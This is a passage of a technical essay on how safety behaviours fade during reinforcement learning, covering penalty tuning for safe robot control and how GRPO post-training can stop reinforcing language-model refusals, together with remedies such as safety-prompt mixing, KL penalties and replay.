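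Tuning can also weaken or remove the penalty for a danger while that danger is absent. Even under plain PPO, the half-cheetah seldom broke the speed limit without its front leg. If the cost stays below 25 for a long time, the ordinary rule lowers the penalty weight, possibly to zero. When the leg returns, the agent can run fast again with little or no penalty for speeding. The automatically adjusted penalty in SAGE, the driving system with a fear signal, has the same weakness.

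### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues replaced the ordinary rule with PID control (proportional, integral and derivative control), a standard method in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit. I is the running total of these differences, kept at or above zero, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The first term responds at once to a violation, the second removes violations that persist, and the third raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

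They tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without touching hazards. With the ordinary rule, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping rewards relatively high, and in a task with a four-legged robot the derivative term also prevented the overshoot. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

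In the later experiments on damaged robots, CPPO-PID had a lower average cost than PPO-Lagrangian on both runners, though results varied too much across the five seeds to be sure of the difference. The rule also needs careful tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that settings that work on one task rarely work on others. Their replacement estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, and it reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%. The newest proposal, *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026), changes the rule so that the weight does not jump between extremes. It kept the average cost within the limit in all six test settings.

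Forgetting and oscillation can occur together when a network sets a separate penalty weight for each state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that a changing policy visits different states, and the network can then erase valid penalties for states that are still hazardous. They add an immediate penalty that grows with the square of the violation, and train the network towards a calculated target for each state. Across eight simulated tasks with five runs each, the method reduced the oscillation and achieved the best overall balance of reward and safety.

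The experiments do not measure how much of the improvement came from less forgetting. The network still learns its penalties from a replay buffer, which holds 2 million transitions in a training run of 4 million steps. If the buffer is first-in-first-out, it loses the hazards that the agent met only early in training.

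## Language models: dangers that stop giving a training signal

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and a program or another model scores them. As with the Pong agent, developers usually train the model on its latest answers and then discard them.

A developer can give a language model a harmful request at any time, and a bad answer during training hurts nobody. A robot, by contrast, gathers no experience of the dock edge if it never goes near it. A model that carries out long tasks on a computer is closer to the robot, because it meets some dangers, such as a chance to delete someone's files, only through its own earlier actions.

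A harmful request can stop affecting the model even if it stays in the training set, because the standard method learns only from differences between answers.

### Scoring answers against one another

In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16. Each answer i receives a reward Rᵢ. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, give the advantage as

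Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

As in Pong, a positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one less likely.

Developers can use the same method to teach refusals. *AlphaAlign* (2025) describes a reward that compares a simple check for refusal with a label for whether the request was harmful. If a model refuses a harmful request in 15 of 16 answers, each refusal has an advantage of about 0.26 and the single failure has one of −3.87, so the update strongly discourages the failure. If all 16 answers are refusals, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the reward part of the update. The same happens if the model complies all 16 times.

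If each answer fails with probability p, the answers in a group of G all fail or all succeed with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the model must write an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers to produce at least one success and one failure.

| Chance that an answer fails | Groups of 16 that give a signal | Answers needed for one success and one failure |
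|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 10 |
| 999 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1,000 |

The corrective signal therefore returns only as the model starts failing again. With 1,000 harmful prompts and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on each, about 16 prompts give a signal in each pass through the data, which may be enough. But if the weakness involves an unusual kind of request that appears only once in the training set, the model would need about 63 passes, on average, to get one signal. The last row of the table shows that the signal also disappears if the model starts failing almost every time, because there are no safe answers left to reinforce.

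Graded scores avoid exact ties but don't solve the problem. Suppose a scoring model gives 0.98 to half of the refusals and 0.99 to the other half because of their wording. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages −1 and 1, as large as if half of the answers had been harmful. The prompt now produces a strong training signal, but it rewards wording rather than avoiding the danger.

Some methods discard uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of ones with both right and wrong answers. This avoids a lot of wasted training, since uniform groups made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch in two runs that Le and colleagues examined. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft AI's technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 as one example of the practice.

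Dynamic sampling keeps rare failures, because a group with one bad answer is mixed and stays in the batch. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that this does not preserve a signal for prompts the model can already solve. Other prompts take their places in the batch, and the resulting updates can change the model's behaviour on the solved ones. GRESO is riskier because it predicts from a prompt's history whether the answers will be uniform, and if so, often skips the prompt before the model writes any. If the model has long refused a request, there would then be fewer chances to detect a new failure on it.

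### Solved problems that the model loses again

Several studies from 2026 tested what happens to prompts that a model has already solved. They used maths, code and puzzles rather than harmful requests.

In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, with 16 answers per problem. Late in training, the model got all 16 answers right on about a quarter of the problems in a batch. After one more round of updates, its accuracy on those problems was about 95%. Liao and colleagues attribute the drop to the updates, but chance could explain much of it. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all 16 answers right in 44% of attempts at 16 answers, so the problems with perfect scores include some that the model still sometimes gets wrong. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, problems with a perfect score would average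 94% on a second attempt by the unchanged model. In the actual data, more problems lie near the two extremes, which would raise that figure, so the updates may still account for part of the drop.

*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results in 269 of 1,275 reviews of previously solved prompts, or 21%. The same caution applies to this number. In the paper's controlled comparison, the model reviewed the same solved prompts either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps. Retention fell further behind that of the immediate-review group as the delay increased. Immediate review also provides extra practice, so the gap does not measure forgetting alone.

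Another analysis covered 292 problems that the original model solved sometimes, but no more than half the time. After ordinary GRPO, the model could no longer solve 11.0% of them, compared with 6.8% when training included regular reviews.

Shen and colleagues measured forgetting more directly, by subtracting the model's current success rate on each prompt from the best rate it had reached at any checkpoint. In one maths experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on each problem rose by an average of 28.2 percentage points at its peak, but the model had lost 17.5 of those points by the end. Across their experiments, individual prompts switched back and forth between solved and unsolved, although the set of training prompts never changed.

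To isolate the cause, the researchers collected the successful answers from GRPO runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. One copy of the model saw the answers in their original order, and another saw them shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. A Llama model learning to code lost 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. Both copies saw the same answers, so the changing mix of data must have caused the difference.

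They then repeated the experiment with the answers from all-correct groups included. The losses for the Llama model were almost the same, at 12.5 and 4.1 points. The missing signal from solved prompts is therefore not the only cause of forgetting, and restoring that signal may not be enough to prevent it.

The most severe case involved puzzles in which letters stand for digits. As the model forgot solutions, it stopped producing any correct answers to these puzzles, and the share of prompts that gave a training signal fell to zero. Learning largely stopped within 150 steps, and the model finished at 31.8%, compared with 58.6% when it also trained on its earlier successes. A forgotten danger should be easier to correct at first, because when it returns, some answers fail while others are still safe, and this mix gives a signal. The signal would disappear, as it did with the puzzles, only if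 the model changed so much between two visits to a prompt that it no longer gave any safe answers.

Forgetting was also worst on problems that the original model rarely solved. A model with well-established refusals starts out refusing harmful requests almost every time, so these results may overstate its risk of forgetting to refuse.

### What happens to safe behaviour

Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods at similar performance on a new task. Models forgot more when their answers on the new task had moved further from the original model's. The researchers measured this distance by the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. Among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement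 learning tends to find one close to the original, while supervised fine-tuning can end up far away.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) traces the advantage to training on the model's own current answers. REINFORCE, a simpler method than GRPO, could be just as resistant to forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had written before training caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, attributes the difference to the source of the examples. Reinforcement learning draws them from the model itself, while supervised fine-tuning draws them from a target distribution that may contain answers the model would hardly ever give.

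These findings are compatible with the losses Shen and colleagues measured, because a method can cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and still cause a lot. Average scores on older tasks also provide little information about rare dangers. If a failure rises from 1 in 10,000 answers to 1 in 1,000, it becomes ten times as common, but the average changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

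In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models on five sets of harmful requests before and after reinforcement learning on maths or code. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8. The results were less uniform on the largest set, which has 1,000 requests.

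| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Maths, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |

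Both decreases came from a maths model that answered most harmful requests to begin with. The rate rose in the other four cases. Three of these rises are small enough to be chance, but the rise for the 32-billion-parameter model is almost four standard errors. That model had the strongest refusals at the start. Its rate hardly changed on the four smaller sets. Supervised fine-tuning did it far more damage, giving rates of 27.5% and 50.3% in two cases.

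Cho and colleagues also proved that safety stays constant if success at the task and safety are statistically independent across the model's ways of answering. Without independence, they proved that safety changes by at most the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of distance. This limit can be too loose to help. It exceeds 100 percentage points if training moves all the probability to correct answers that the original model gave less than half the time. Their training stopped early, so the results provide little evidence about long runs.

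In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found a clear loss of a different safe behaviour, admitting that a question has no answer. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 solvable maths problems. Afterwards, all four said "I don't know" to unanswerable questions less often, and in one model the rate fell from 30% to 8%.

Forgetting is only one possible reason. On a solvable problem, "I don't know" earned the same zero reward as a wrong answer, so guessing could only help. The training discouraged admitting ignorance, whereas in the usual cycle of forgetting, training only stops reinforcing a behaviour. A model that admitted ignorance 30% of the time had also not mastered the skill.

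*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used GRPO to safety-train models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The models' safety scores were vulnerable to this second stage, but a modified form of GRPO that prepares a model for later changes preserved them better. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) suggests that refusals can be fragile because models often learn to answer all kinds of harmful requests with the same stock refusal. This response is easy to learn, but later fine-tuning can easily overwrite it.

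None of these studies observed a model learn a refusal by reinforcement learning, lose it during further reinforcement learning after the failures had disappeared, and then fail again. Shen and colleagues observed models learn, lose and relearn solutions, but these were solutions to puzzles, where a wrong answer is not dangerous. The full cycle is plausible for dangers in language models, but so far there is evidence only for its separate parts.

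### Keeping safety prompts in the mix

The most direct remedy is to keep asking the model about the danger. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for answering that it did not know. On one set of unanswerable maths questions, three of the four models then did so 79% to 85% of the time, compared with 8% or less after ordinary training. The fourth, a small maths model, reached only 4%. The behaviour also carried over to factual questions, although the added problems were all mathematical. Accuracy fell only modestly on most solvable problems, but it fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on one set of competition problems.

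*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which studied supervised fine-tuning, found that training on too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests. Harmless prompts in the same mix, like the 1,000 in the GRPO safety training, can counteract this.

As with the robots' recorded failures, a fixed share of each batch keeps the situation appearing in training, but under GRPO it does not guarantee a training signal. The unanswerable questions worked partly because the models often got them wrong. Once a model handles them correctly every time, they produce uniform groups too.

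### Penalties for moving away

Many developers subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the current model and a fixed reference model. This penalty also applies to uniform groups, so it can protect a refusal even when the reward gives no signal, but DAPO omits it.

The protection depends on the reference model. One that already refuses harmful requests helps to preserve refusals, while one from before safety training pulls the trained model back towards its old behaviour. Shen and colleagues found that the penalty preserved most solutions in coding, where the original model could already solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts. In maths, where the original model had more to learn, the penalty prevented less forgetting than replaying old successes did.

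The penalty is also weak against rare failures. If a failure rises from one in a million answers to one in a thousand, the divergence may increase by only about 0.006. With a penalty weight of 0.001, which Cho and colleagues used for their largest model, this lowers the reward by about six millionths of a point, which a tiny gain elsewhere would outweigh.

Liao and colleagues instead compare the model with its previous version, and only on prompts where every answer was correct. Their penalty begins when the probability of a word, or part of a word, changes by more than about 1% between updates. The model scored 44.6% on 30 competition problems with the penalty and 40.4% without it, a difference of 10 answers out of 240. Like CHAIN's penalty on churn, this one allows slow drift. A probability that changes by slightly less than the limit at each of 1,000 updates can change by a factor of about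 22,000 without triggering the penalty.

### Learning from uniform groups

Le and colleagues give uniform groups a signal of their own. Their method, RL-ZVP, rewards all-correct groups and penalises all-wrong ones. In an all-correct group, the advantage of each word is

A = αH

where α is a constant and H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about which word to choose. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the method raised accuracy by 2.84 percentage points over GRPO for a small model and 5.15 for a larger one.

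For a refusal, this signal is weakest when the model is most certain. Suppose refusing depends on a single choice between two words. If the model chooses the wrong one 1 time in 1,000, the entropy is about 0.008. At 1 time in 100, it is 0.056, seven times as high. The method can therefore respond to a weakening refusal before any failure appears in a group, which GRPO cannot do. Le and colleagues tested accuracy rather than forgetting, so whether this works in practice is unknown. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) replaces entropy with an estimate of whether each word is likely to be correct, and reports an average improvement of 3.2% over RL-ZVP when both train only on uniform groups.

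Another option is to make failures more common during training. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, on prompts that have stopped giving a signal. In the two-word example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. The share of 16-answer groups that give a signal then rises from 1.6% to about 15%. The failures cause no harm in training, but they may differ from those the model would produce at its normal temperature.

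### Replaying successes and failures

Shen and colleagues store the model's correct answers and keep training it to reproduce them alongside ordinary GRPO. In the maths experiment where the model had lost 17.5 points, this reduced the drop to 4.5 points and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. It also kept training stable at learning rates that made ordinary GRPO collapse.

Their rule for choosing what to replay would drop a prompt once the model has learned to refuse it. The rule weights each prompt by the share of wrong answers in its most recent group of answers. If all of them were right, the weight is zero, and the prompt is not replayed until another group contains a wrong answer. Giving every safety prompt a small minimum weight would fix this.

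ReMind, a review method from Qin and colleagues, stores only the prompts and has the model answer them again. When reviews made up about 2% of training, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 60.25 to 64.06, and adding more reviews did not help. But a prompt leaves the queue after one perfect review. With eight answers per review, a model that fails to refuse 1 time in 1,000 would still get a perfect review more than 99% of the time. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a method that reuses the prompts with the strongest learning signal, so that method would also skip prompts the model has already learned to refuse reliably.

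A model can generate its own replay data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), this eliminated forgetting in a very small model trained, without reinforcement learning, on four simple tasks in sequence. But a model might seldom generate situations that involve a rare danger.

Replaying old failures, as Self-ReSET does, could restore the contrast that GRPO needs. Liao and colleagues describe a related method, NGRPO, that adds an imaginary correct answer to groups in which every answer is wrong. Conversely, a developer could add a recorded harmful answer to 15 fresh refusals. The harmful answer would then have an advantage of −3.87, and the refusals would be reinforced without the model failing again. The experiments described here did not test this for refusals.
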